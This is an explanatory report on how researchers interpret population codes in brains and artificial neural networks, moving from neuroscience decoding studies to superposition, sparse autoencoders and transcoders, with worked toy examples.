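# How to work out what a neural network's internal codes mean from their inputs, outputs and history

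## What a population code is and what gives clues to its meaning

In a population code, many units together carry a piece of information that no single unit carries alone. The units may be nerve cells in a brain, which signal by firing electrical pulses, or the simple computing elements of an artificial neural network, each of which holds a number. Brains and large networks represent most things this way. The patterns have no labels, so recording ten thousand units gives ten thousand numbers without showing what they mean. In this report, a "code" is the particular pattern whose meaning is in question, and "decoding" it means finding out what it stands for.

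The cricket has one of the smallest population codes known. It senses wind direction with four neurons. Keemink and van Rossum (2025), in *Biases in neural population codes with a few active neurons*, model each neuron as having a preferred wind direction, 90 degrees from the next neuron's, and a response that falls off as the wind turns away from it. Without noise, their formula gives a response of 1.00 in the first neuron and 0.09 in each of its two neighbours when the wind is exactly in the first neuron's preferred direction. If the wind turns 45 degrees towards the second neuron's preferred direction, the first and second neurons both respond at 0.73 and the other two do not respond. If we knew only that the first neuron's response was 0.73, the wind could be 45 degrees to either side of that neuron's preferred direction. The neighbours' responses distinguish these two possibilities,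 so the wind direction has to be read from the pattern of responses across the neurons.

Keemink and van Rossum give the usual reasons why brains code in this way: the information survives noise and the death of individual neurons, and the population can convey a great deal. (Four neurons leave little margin. The paper is mostly about the systematic errors that appear when so few are active, and these shrink as the population grows.)

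### Local and distributed codes

The alternative is a local code, with one unit for each thing. Textbooks often illustrate it with the "grandmother cell", an imaginary neuron that fires only when its owner sees her grandmother. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) set out the contrast that researchers still use in *Distributed Representations*. In a distributed code, each entity corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities. Four on/off units can stand for only four things with a local code, while a distributed code can use all sixteen of their possible patterns.

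A distributed code can also be more accurate than a local one. Suppose a set of units has to register where a dot lies on a sheet of paper. In the local scheme, each unit covers one small square, and the dot activates one unit. In the distributed scheme, each unit covers a large circle, the circles overlap, and the dot activates every unit whose circle contains it. As the dot moves, the pattern changes each time it crosses the edge of a circle. Larger circles make each unit less specific, but they put more edges in the dot's path, so the whole pattern locates it more precisely. Hinton and colleagues calculate that accuracy is proportional to n·r^(k−1), where n is the number of units, r is the radius of the zone each unit covers and k is how many numbers are needed to specify the thing being represented. An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers, so doubling the radius makes the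 code 32 times as accurate. With local codes, doubling the accuracy for the same edge would take 64 times as many units. The distributed code has this advantage only when few things are present at once, because different arrangements of many crowded dots can produce the same pattern.

In a local code, each unit is what Hinton and colleagues call a handle, to which a name can be attached, and the network's builder can tell what each part stands for. A distributed code has no such handles, which makes its parts harder to interpret, and examining its units one at a time gives confusing results. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that single neurons in both brains and artificial networks seem to respond to several unrelated kinds of thing.

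Distributed codes give an interpreter some clues to their meaning, because similar patterns have similar effects on the rest of the network. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its connections also alters what follows from the pattern for gorillas, because the two patterns overlap. An interpreter can therefore learn about a code from other codes with similar patterns. A distributed code can also be confined to one part of the system. Hinton and colleagues expected a brain to have separate modules for very different kinds of content, with distributed codes inside each module. Knowing the module narrows the search. A pattern in a region that responds more to faces than to objects probably concerns faces, but its location does not reveal whose. The meaning of language is spread across more of the brain. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He,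 Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) cites brain-imaging work in which listening to a story engaged many regions, which often responded more to particular topics such as family or colour.

### A transformer has labels at both ends

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table called the embedding then supplies a fixed list of numbers for each token. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the network keeps for every position in the text. The network then applies a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a bank of neurons that works on each position separately. Each part computes something from the current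 vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, another table, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model considers it to come next.

Because the layers only ever add, the vector at any depth is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out in a form equivalent to this:

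h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding, and a_k and m_k are what the attention and MLP parts of layer k added. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The formula leaves out a rescaling step that real models include. The list of numbers at one layer and one position is called an activation vector, and researchers use these vectors for almost everything they try to decode in a language model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the length of the residual stream as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

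The embedding and the unembedding have known meanings because each row of either table belongs to a particular token. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, where the embedding feeds straight into the unembedding. The whole model reduces to a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so nothing needs decoding. GPT-3 has 96 layers between the two tables, and the vector halfway through them contains dozens of additions whose meanings nobody specified. That vector need not resemble a row of either table. Elhage and colleagues also found that in larger models, both tables were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. This leaves most of the dimensions free for intermediate results, which may not correspond to any token.

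A brain is in a roughly similar position. An experimenter who chooses a picture or sound knows what reaches the sensory areas, and can observe the speech and movement that other areas produce. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses reading as an example of what happens in between. Circuits in the brain turn lines and curves into recognizable words, and the reader has no access to most of that processing, but can describe some of what the brain is doing, such as forming a mental image or a deliberate plan. According to Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, a plot of one neuron's firing against the stimulus is still among the most direct descriptions of the code in many sensory systems. In higher areas, neurons often respond to mixtures of stimulus, memory and decision, and can change what they respond to within a single trial.

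The comparison is loose. A brain has no unembedding table, and its areas consist of different cells, whereas every layer of a transformer adds to the same vector.

### A code with four units

A toy network with four units is enough to show what reading a code involves. Suppose that it represents "bridge" by activity in the first two units together. As a direction in the space of possible activities, the code is

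u = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 ≈ (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)

The division by √2 gives the direction a length of exactly 1. On some sentence the four units have the activity h = (3, 3, 0, 0). To read the code, multiply each unit's activity by the matching entry of u and add up the results:

u·h = 3 × 0.71 + 3 × 0.71 + 0 + 0 ≈ 4.24

This dot product measures how far the activity extends in the direction u, like the length of the shadow h would cast on a line along u. It equals the length of h times the cosine of the angle between h and u. Bayones and colleagues describe the cosine by itself as a simple measure of how alike two population states are, whatever their strength. It is 1 when two patterns point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The dot product and the cosine can disagree, as a few other activities of the same four units show.

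| Activity h | Reading u·h | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 0, 0) | 4.24 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 4.24 | 0.71 |
| (6, 0, 0, 0) | 4.24 | 0.71 |
| (3, −3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 3, 3) | 0 | 0 |

With (3, 3, 3, 3), the bridge code is as strong as before, but the network is also representing something else. The activity (6, 0, 0, 0) gives the same reading although the second unit is inactive, so a high reading alone does not prove that the full pattern is present. With (3, −3, 0, 0), the reading is zero even though both "bridge" units are far from zero. Reading a code this way also assumes that the network represents the concept as a direction. Barez and colleagues judge that this assumption holds in some settings and fails in others. Real codes also often overlap, so choosing the direction is itself a problem.

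The individual units of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If we rotate the toy network by 45 degrees in the plane of its first two units, u becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and h becomes (4.24, 0, 0, 0). The distributed code is now a local one, but the reading is still 4.24. The neurons inside an MLP can't be freely rotated like this, because each applies its own nonlinear function to its own input, so it makes more sense to ask what a single neuron there means.

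### The clues, and what they should add up to

The numbers (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) have no inherent connection to bridges, so we can learn what they refer to only from what the code is associated with. Three kinds of association give clues. The first is what evokes the code, which we can find by running many sentences through the network and seeing which give a high reading. The second is what the code promotes, meaning which words become likelier when the reading is high, and how the network's behaviour changes when someone adds u to its activity or subtracts it (called steering). The third is where the code occurred before, in earlier text or during training.

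The first two clues work because they lead back to the network's labelled inputs and outputs. In small transformers, Elhage and colleagues could rewrite the whole computation as a sum of paths, each running from an input token to an output token. The case for looking at history is older. In the memory models of Hinton and colleagues, an inactive pattern exists nowhere in the network. The connections can re-create it, and if it is a genuine memory, they can do so because an earlier occurrence changed them. But a stable pattern may also arise from the combined traces of several earlier patterns, so a code need not have a single origin.

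Sharkey and colleagues say we understand a network's decision-making when we can predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical end, such as controlling it. For a single code to represent a concept, Barez and colleagues require that its activity predict the concept and that it be causally relevant to the concept's presence or expression. Their example is a neuron that is strongly active whenever the current word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and moves the output towards or away from blue things when someone turns it up or down.

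In the toy code, if the description "bridge" is right, it should predict readings on sentences that nobody used to arrive at it. If all the sentences that suggested the label were about the Golden Gate Bridge, "bridge" and "San Francisco" fit equally well, and a sentence about a stone footbridge in Wales will separate them. The description should also predict effects. Adding 2u to the activity raises the reading from 4.24 to 6.24 and should make the network more inclined to write about bridges. Subtracting 4.24u brings the reading to zero and should weaken that inclination, unless the network also represents bridges in some other way. Barez and colleagues raise this possibility about refusal in language models. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

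A description of a code should predict both when the code is active and what it does, but it may get only one of these right. He and colleagues warn that a researcher may read information from a neural population even though the system doesn't use that information, or may pick up something that merely accompanies the thing of interest. A code might be active at every mention of a bridge, but its only effect might be to make the word "toll" more likely. Whether it then means "bridge" or "toll" depends partly on one's theory of reference, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right. There may also be no word for what a code means. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, and leave open whether people have a name for it. The correct description of such a code might be long and clumsy, but it would still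 have to predict both the code's activity and its effects.

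## How neuroscientists decode population codes in the brain

Neuroscientists were reading population codes decades before anyone had a large language model to interpret. A classic case comes from the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, studied 475 neurons there in two rhesus monkeys, which reached from a central point to targets in eight directions. Like the cricket's wind-sensing neurons, each of these neurons had a preferred direction, in this case a direction of arm movement. A cosine describes its firing well:

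d = b + k·cos θ

Here d is the neuron's firing rate, θ is the angle between the reach and the preferred direction, b is the average rate, and k is how strongly direction affects the rate. The curve is so broad that many neurons are active during any reach, and the direction can't be determined from any one of them.

### The population vector

Georgopoulos and colleagues combined the neurons by letting each one cast a "vote" for its own preferred direction:

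P = w_1·C_1 + w_2·C_2 + … + w_N·C_N

C_i is an arrow of length 1 pointing in neuron i's preferred direction. In the simplest version, the weight w_i is the neuron's firing rate minus its average rate. If a neuron fires below its average rate, its weight is negative and its weighted arrow points in the opposite direction. The sum of the weighted arrows, P, is the population vector.

For example, four neurons on a flat surface each have an average rate of 20 impulses per second and a k of 10. The arm moves to the right, 30 degrees above the horizontal.

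| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.7 | +8.7 | 8.7 to the right |
| Up | 25.0 | +5.0 | 5.0 upwards |
| Left | 11.3 | −8.7 | 8.7 to the right |
| Down | 15.0 | −5.0 | 5.0 upwards |

The votes add up to 17.3 to the right and 10 upwards, giving an arrow at exactly 30 degrees. If the "left" neuron dies, the sum falls to 8.7 to the right and 10 upwards, and the arrow turns to 49 degrees. With hundreds of neurons, losing a few makes little difference. Georgopoulos and colleagues prove that the method is exact if the preferred directions are evenly spread and the neurons' tuning meets two further conditions.

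In the monkeys, the population vector missed the true direction by 14.6 degrees on average. Georgopoulos and colleagues tried twelve ways of setting the weights. The average error ranged from 9.8 to 34.9 degrees, and raw firing rates gave the worst results. Adding neurons made the estimate steadier up to about 150 neurons, but helped little beyond that. In one example, the vector pointed in the right direction 160 milliseconds before the arm moved.

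### Encoding and decoding models

The cosine formula is an encoding model, which predicts neural activity from a known variable outside the brain, usually a stimulus. The population vector is a decoding model, which uses neural activity to infer the stimulus or, as here, to predict the behaviour.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain what can and cannot be concluded when an encoding or decoding model succeeds. If a decoder works on recordings that were not used to fit it, the brain region contains information about whatever the decoder decodes. Most decoders are linear, which means they take a weighted sum (a dot product) of the activities. When a linear decoder succeeds, a neuron with inputs from enough of the region could extract the same information in one step.

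Successful decoding may still reveal very little about the code. A decoder that distinguishes one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog would work on recordings from the retina, because any two different pictures produce different patterns there. To support the claim that a region separates cats from dogs, the decoder has to succeed with new cats and new dogs. Even then, it might depend on the shape of the ears or the shape of the eyes, and finding out which would take specially designed pictures. Many decoders that reconstruct a whole picture from brain activity contain a model of what natural images look like, so some of the detail in a sharp reconstruction may come from that model rather than from the recorded activity.

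A decoder's weights don't reliably show which measurements carry information about the stimulus. Suppose one measurement contains a signal plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so it gives the second a large weight even though that measurement carries no information about the stimulus.

Encoding models of the senses run in the same direction as the brain's processing, so they can serve as theories of what a region computes. The characteristic error in interpreting them is to assume that a successful model's features are the ones the brain uses, which the neuroscientist Jörn Diedrichsen named the feature fallacy. Suppose a neuron's response to animals fits the formula 3 × size + 1 × speed, which can also be written as 2 × (size + speed) + 1 × (size − speed). The two formulas make identical predictions, so their success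 can't show whether the neuron is tuned to size and speed or to the two combinations. Researchers usually add an assumption about which weights are likely, but Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that this still leaves infinitely many equivalent sets of features. They conclude that researchers can learn little from one model's success unless they compare it with many others.

On their account, a pattern of activity represents something only if it serves to convey that information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. The population vector meets this condition better than most decoders, because it relates brain activity to the behaviour that activity produces. But reaching in a given direction also requires certain muscles to contract in a certain order. Some neuroscientists have since modelled motor cortex as a system with simple, nearly rhythmic dynamics, from which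 the patterns of muscle activity can be built up. That model also fits the recordings well, so decoding direction from the neurons does not establish that they represent direction.

### Concept cells and new associations

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. The electrodes can also record individual neurons while the patient looks at pictures. Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded 993 units (single neurons, or a few that the electrode could not separate) in eight patients. They showed each patient roughly 90 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, and 132 units responded to at least one. They then tried different pictures of whatever had produced a response. Fifty-one units kept responding to the same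 person or thing across very different views. One fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other faces. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A written name looks nothing like a face, so this unit can't have been responding to a facial feature.

Neurons like these, now known as concept cells, closely resemble the hypothetical grandmother cell. But the electrodes sampled only about a thousand units out of a vast number, and the patients saw only a small selection of the people they knew. If just one neuron in the brain stood for Jennifer Aniston, the chance of finding it would have been negligible. It is far more likely that many neurons respond to her and that each also responds to other things the patients weren't shown. Some units did respond to two related people, such as two actresses from the same television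 series.

In *Rapid encoding of new memories by individual neurons in the human brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) observed such cells acquiring new associations. They recorded more than 600 neurons in 14 patients and looked for neurons that responded to a picture of a person but not to a picture of a place, or the other way round. They then showed the patient a composite picture of that person at that place. Within a few trials, many of the responsive neurons also began to fire for the other picture on its own, but not for unrelated pictures. If a neuron had been labelled with a person's name at the start of the session, the label would have been incomplete by the end. Someone who tested the neuron only afterwards might have looked for something the person and the place had in common, when it responded to both because the patient had just seen them together.

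### Automatic labels for the visual cortex

Electrodes record from very few neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, but it measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Much recent work relies on the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each looked at about 10,000 photographs in a scanner with a 7-tesla (7T) magnet, which gives unusually fine detail.

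*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) labels patterns in these recordings without a human interpreter. Its pipeline first breaks the activity of each visual region into component patterns, using standard statistical methods and sparse autoencoders, which represent activity as a sum of a few features from a large set. It then collects the photographs that evoke each pattern most strongly. One AI model captions them, and another proposes what they have in common. The pooled proposals form a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts, and the pipeline scores each pattern by how often a concept appears in the pattern's top photographs. Sparse autoencoders alone produced about 9,000 patterns with a score above 0.5. The labels include open mouths, bent knees and, in a region known for responding to bodies, surfing and frisbee.

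Wasserman and colleagues enlarged their data by using an encoding model to predict responses to about 120,000 photographs that nobody had viewed in the scanner. With the best combination of methods, an average of 250 concepts per person matched some pattern at a score above 0.5, but only 105 did so without the predicted responses. The scoring rule can also double the score of a rare concept, so a score of 0.5 may mean that only a quarter of the top photographs show the concept. Wasserman and colleagues say that targeted experiments are needed to confirm the new labels.

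Photographs of surfing also contain water and a person in a particular pose, so a label based only on the photographs that most strongly activate a brain region can't show which of these the region responds to. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, tested this kind of label for 260 concepts. For each concept, they generated pictures that contained it, copies edited to remove it while leaving the rest much the same, and pictures of related things (for surfing, these included waves and a man fishing). They then used an encoding model to predict the brain's responses. In one person, 73.4% of the regions that an earlier method had chosen only because they responded strongly to a concept failed the test, including the region for surfing. Its predicted response was about as strong when the surfing was removed, so it was probably detecting water, people or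 body pose.

The test is strict because it compares the average response to the concept with the response to whichever alternatives excite each voxel most, so a region can fail even if it prefers the concept on average. When Golbari and colleagues chose voxels for their specificity, false positives fell to 23%, partly because their method then produced no candidate region for some concepts. The chosen voxels also did better on real recordings of people looking at the concept and at related things, though the responses to the edited pictures were all predicted.

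In *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026) analysed individual voxels. They trained an encoding model on 83,071 voxels from four people, found which patches of a photograph most affected the prediction for a given voxel, and turned those patches into a verbal description. An image editor then added what was described to photographs that had barely excited the voxel, or removed it from photographs that had excited it strongly. The predicted response rose or fell as expected. In a region known for responding to faces, one voxel's description mentioned chefs' and sports uniforms, another's glasses and hats, and a third's close-ups of animal faces.

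Grosbard and colleagues did not scan anyone looking at the edited photographs, and they acknowledge that their evidence is causal for the model and only correlational for the brain. The model explains 30% of the variation in a voxel's responses on average, so an edit that changes the prediction might leave the real voxel unaffected. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) has the same limitation because it removes or amplifies visual elements of a picture and measures the change in predicted responses. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) edits the fMRI recording itself. It adds a direction associated with some concept, then passes the result through a fixed decoder to see how the decoded picture changes. This resembles steering, except that the edited activity never goes back into a brain, so the experiment can show only how the edit changes the decoder's output.

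### Letter counts and the auditory cortex

For language, researchers can use a language model's activation vectors as the features of an encoding model. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) argues that brains and language models have arrived at similar solutions, in which geometric relations between patterns capture everything from sounds to meanings. Text models predict brain activity well. They even predict activity in the auditory cortex when people listen to stories, although these models have never had sound as input.

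Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, found out why text language models can predict activity in the early auditory cortex. They used brain recordings of six people who read and listened to the same stories. For a simple property of the text, such as the number of letters, they estimated the part of the language model's vectors that it could predict, subtracted that part, and fitted the encoding model again. With such properties removed, the text models lost almost all their ability to predict activity in the early auditory cortex. Words with more letters usually have more phonemes (speech sounds), so vectors that reflect the letters can predict brain activity that tracks the sounds.

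The same procedure shows where the models' success is more meaningful. Removing the letter count from BERT, an early text model, cut its success at predicting activity during reading by 80 to 100% in the early visual cortex, but by no more than 20% in the regions that process language later. Models trained on speech did much worse in those later regions, where their predictions were no better than chance once Oota and colleagues had removed the simple features.

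Toneva, one of the researchers, writes in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) that they caught the error only because neuroscientists already understood the auditory cortex fairly well. In a less familiar region, they could have mistaken the same correlation for a discovery.

In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) tried to make the comparison between language models and brains easier to interpret. Eight people listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a 7T scanner. The encoding model used sparse autoencoder features instead of a language model's raw vectors, and a person can name many of these features from the text that activates them. It also included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are. For voxels that respond most to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted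 the responses about as well as the full model did. Content mattered for other voxels, and of 160 that respond more to abstract sentences, 156 responded less when a feature for scenery was active.

Lepori and colleagues also examined 160 voxels that responded reliably but fitted neither description. Thirty-two of them shared a profile of ten features, several of which concerned people, emotions and possessive pronouns. A search of 1,490 more voxels, regardless of their location in the brain, recovered this profile clearly in five of the eight participants. In those five, 80% of the matching voxels lay in a region that other studies associate with reasoning about other people's minds, compared with 23% of voxels that the ten features predicted well but in a different combination. The label "people" therefore predicted the voxels' location, which had played no part in choosing the label, although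 nobody had located the region separately in these participants' own brains. Some effect of word length also remained. Two of the most common features in the language regions tracked the number of tokens in a sentence, which rises when rare words are split into pieces.

### What an experimenter with a brain lacks

All these studies work with partial recordings. Georgopoulos and colleagues assembled their population of 475 neurons from two animals, so the neurons never all acted together in a single reach. Oota and colleagues used story recordings with one measurement about every two seconds, during which a person may hear several words. With an artificial network, an experimenter can save the activity of every unit at every step.

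Neuroscientists cannot run a brain twice from the same starting point. The same sentence evokes a slightly different response each time, so Lepori and colleagues averaged three repetitions and discarded voxels whose responses varied too much. A brain also learns during the experiment, as Ison and colleagues' patients did from a few composite pictures. A trained network with fixed weights, however, gives the same activity for the same input, apart from small rounding differences, so an experimenter can change one word and attribute any larger difference in activity to that change.

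Interventions in the brain are possible but crude. Current from an electrode affects many neurons around its tip, and methods that control chosen neurons with light work mainly in animals. In an artificial network, an experimenter can set any unit to any value and let the rest of the computation continue. For this reason, Toneva recommends treating language models as organisms to experiment on. Her team could find a model's information about word length, disrupt it and see that the model no longer predicted activity in auditory cortex.

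## Choosing which pattern to decode

An experimenter who can record every unit of a language model still has to choose which patterns to interpret. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

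### Superposition

Researchers have usually explained such neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature is a code that somebody proposes as a unit of meaning. With four neurons, only four directions can be at right angles to one another, so a fifth feature has to overlap with at least one of the others.

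In the toy network with four units, the code for "bridge" was u = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2. Suppose that the network also has a code for "dog":

v = (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 ≈ (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0)

Both codes use the first unit, so anyone who watches that unit alone will see it respond to bridges and to dogs. The overlap also affects the readings. On the sentence about a bridge, the activity was h = (3, 3, 0, 0), and the dog code reads

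v·h = 3 × 0.71 + 0 + 0 + 0 ≈ 2.12

although no dog is present. This false reading, called interference, is half as large as the true reading of 4.24 because the cosine between u and v is 0.5.

A threshold can remove the interference. If later layers ignore every reading below 3, they register the bridge code but not the dog code. The four units can then hold six codes, one for each pair of units, as long as only one code is present at a time.

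| Code uses units | Reading with a bridge only | Reading with a bridge and a dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (bridge) | 4.24 | 6.36 |
| 1 and 3 (dog) | 2.12 | 6.36 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.12 | 4.24 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.12 | 4.24 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 2.12 |

When a bridge and a dog are both present, the activity is (6, 3, 3, 0), and two codes for absent things also pass the threshold. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Many features of text are probably sparse. Arabic script, for example, makes up 0.13% of the tokens Bricken and colleagues used to train their model. Common features may not need to share neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes toy models in which the most common and important features had their own neurons while rarer ones shared them, and reports clear examples of both arrangements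 in real language models.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. The codes (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 are at right angles, so they don't interfere, but both use the first unit. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others, in which the network represents features nonlinearly or has no separate features to find.

Bricken and colleagues give a further reason to expect mixed neurons. Imagine a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts. Its average loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training lowers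 the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron. After several attempts, Bricken and colleagues gave up trying to train a language model with one meaning per neuron and looked for a way to separate the meanings mixed together in an ordinary model's activity.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Their tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activation vectors as sums of a few features from a long list. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is in an activation vector x:

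f_i = ReLU(e_i·(x − b) + c_i)

Here e_i is a list of weights for feature i, b is a fixed vector that the SAE subtracts from every input, and c_i is an offset. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a negative c_i acts as a threshold. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the active features:

x̂ = b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + f_m·d_m

Each d_i is a direction of length 1. The m directions together are called the dictionary, and m is usually much larger than the number of neurons. A dictionary entry is a direction together with the encoder weights that determine when it is active. The entry doesn't include a definition, so the interpreter still has to find one.

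The encoder's weights for a feature can differ from the feature's direction. In the toy network with only "bridge" and "dog" in the dictionary, the encoder can compute "bridge" from the second unit alone and "dog" from the third alone, each with a weight of √2. For h = (3, 3, 0, 0), this gives 4.24 for "bridge" and 0 for "dog", with no interference. The decoder then returns 4.24u, which reconstructs h exactly.

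Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, over a great many activation vectors, to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ·(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the vector. The second is the sparsity term, weighted by λ. Without the sparsity term, a large dictionary could copy its input and reveal nothing. The term penalizes some ways of rebuilding a vector more than others. A dictionary of single neurons would represent (3, 3, 0, 0) as 3 of the first plus 3 of the second, for a penalty of 6λ. An entry pointing along u needs an activity of only 4.24, for a penalty of 4.24λ. If the two neurons are often active together, training will therefore tend to produce an entry that points along u.

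The loss doesn't measure meaning or what the network does with the vector, so Bricken and colleagues could use a feature's effects on the network's output as a separate check.

"Towards Monosemanticity" trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. The SAEs' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096. A human rater scored samples of neurons and features without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

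One feature was active on Arabic script. Its direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues checked the twenty examples that most strongly activated each neuron and found only one containing Arabic, so someone who studied the neurons one at a time would have missed this feature. An SAE for a second transformer, trained from a different random start, produced a feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the first. But both transformers had learned from the same text, so the match could have reflected the text rather than anything the networks used. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic, which is better evidence that the model used it.

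### Transcoders

An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input vector. A transcoder also has an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity term, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its loss uses |MLP(x) − x̂|² instead of |x − x̂|².

Suppose an MLP adds a code for "toll" whenever the incoming vector contains "bridge" and "payment". An SAE trained on the MLP's output can show that "toll" is present. A transcoder's encoder weights can also show that "bridge" and "payment" in the input led to it, which makes transcoders convenient for tracing connections from one code to another. However, a transcoder is trained only to match the MLP's output, so it may compute that output differently from the MLP.

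### Faults of dictionaries

A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. Each may be easy to describe, but the number of features to describe then depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

Features can also absorb one another, and the sparsity term encourages this. Suppose that a network represents a poodle with two perpendicular directions, one for dogs and one for poodles, each with a strength of 1. With a separate entry for each direction, the sparsity penalty would be 1 + 1 = 2. With a single entry pointing midway between them, it would be √2 ≈ 1.41. Training may therefore build a "poodle" entry that includes the dog direction, and the "dog" feature will then be zero for poodles. A label based on that feature's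 active examples will fit all of them but wrongly imply that the feature is active for poodles. The Arabic feature also has gaps. It is inactive on some occurrences of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic feature is active on exactly those occurrences.

During training, some dictionary features stop activating on any input. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead features to match vectors that the dictionary was reconstructing poorly.

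The part of the activity that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, x − x̂, has no dictionary entries, so it can't be labeled. It may be a small share of the vector and still matter a great deal to the network. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated the effect of replacing the residual stream at a single layer with the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs of the time. The language model then usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that converting prediction quality into training compute is difficult to do well, but that the general point seemed right.

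A dictionary also assumes that each code lies along a single direction, but some codes may lie on curves. For example, as the wind turns through a full circle, the activity of the cricket's four wind-direction neurons traces a closed loop, and an interpreter can't locate the activity on that loop using any single direction. In several language models, the codes for the days of the week lie in order around a ring. A dictionary might cover the ring with seven correctly labeled entries, but the labels would not show that a fixed turn around the ring moves one day ahead. For a quantity that varies continuously, like wind direction, there is no obvious number of entries to use. On a circle of radius 1, entries at 0 and 90 degrees can rebuild a point at 45 degrees with a sparsity penalty of 1.41, but adding an entry at 45 degrees would reduce the penalty to 1. Adding entries at other angles would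 reduce the penalty for other points, so a large dictionary tends to cut a curve into many short pieces.

A code that doesn't appear to lie along a direction may do so when it is described differently. Bricken and colleagues mention an apparent counterexample, from a network trained on the board game Othello, that Nanda resolved this way. The network's code for each square seemed nonlinear when researchers looked for "black" and "white", but it had directions for "mine" and "the opponent's".

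### The return to neurons

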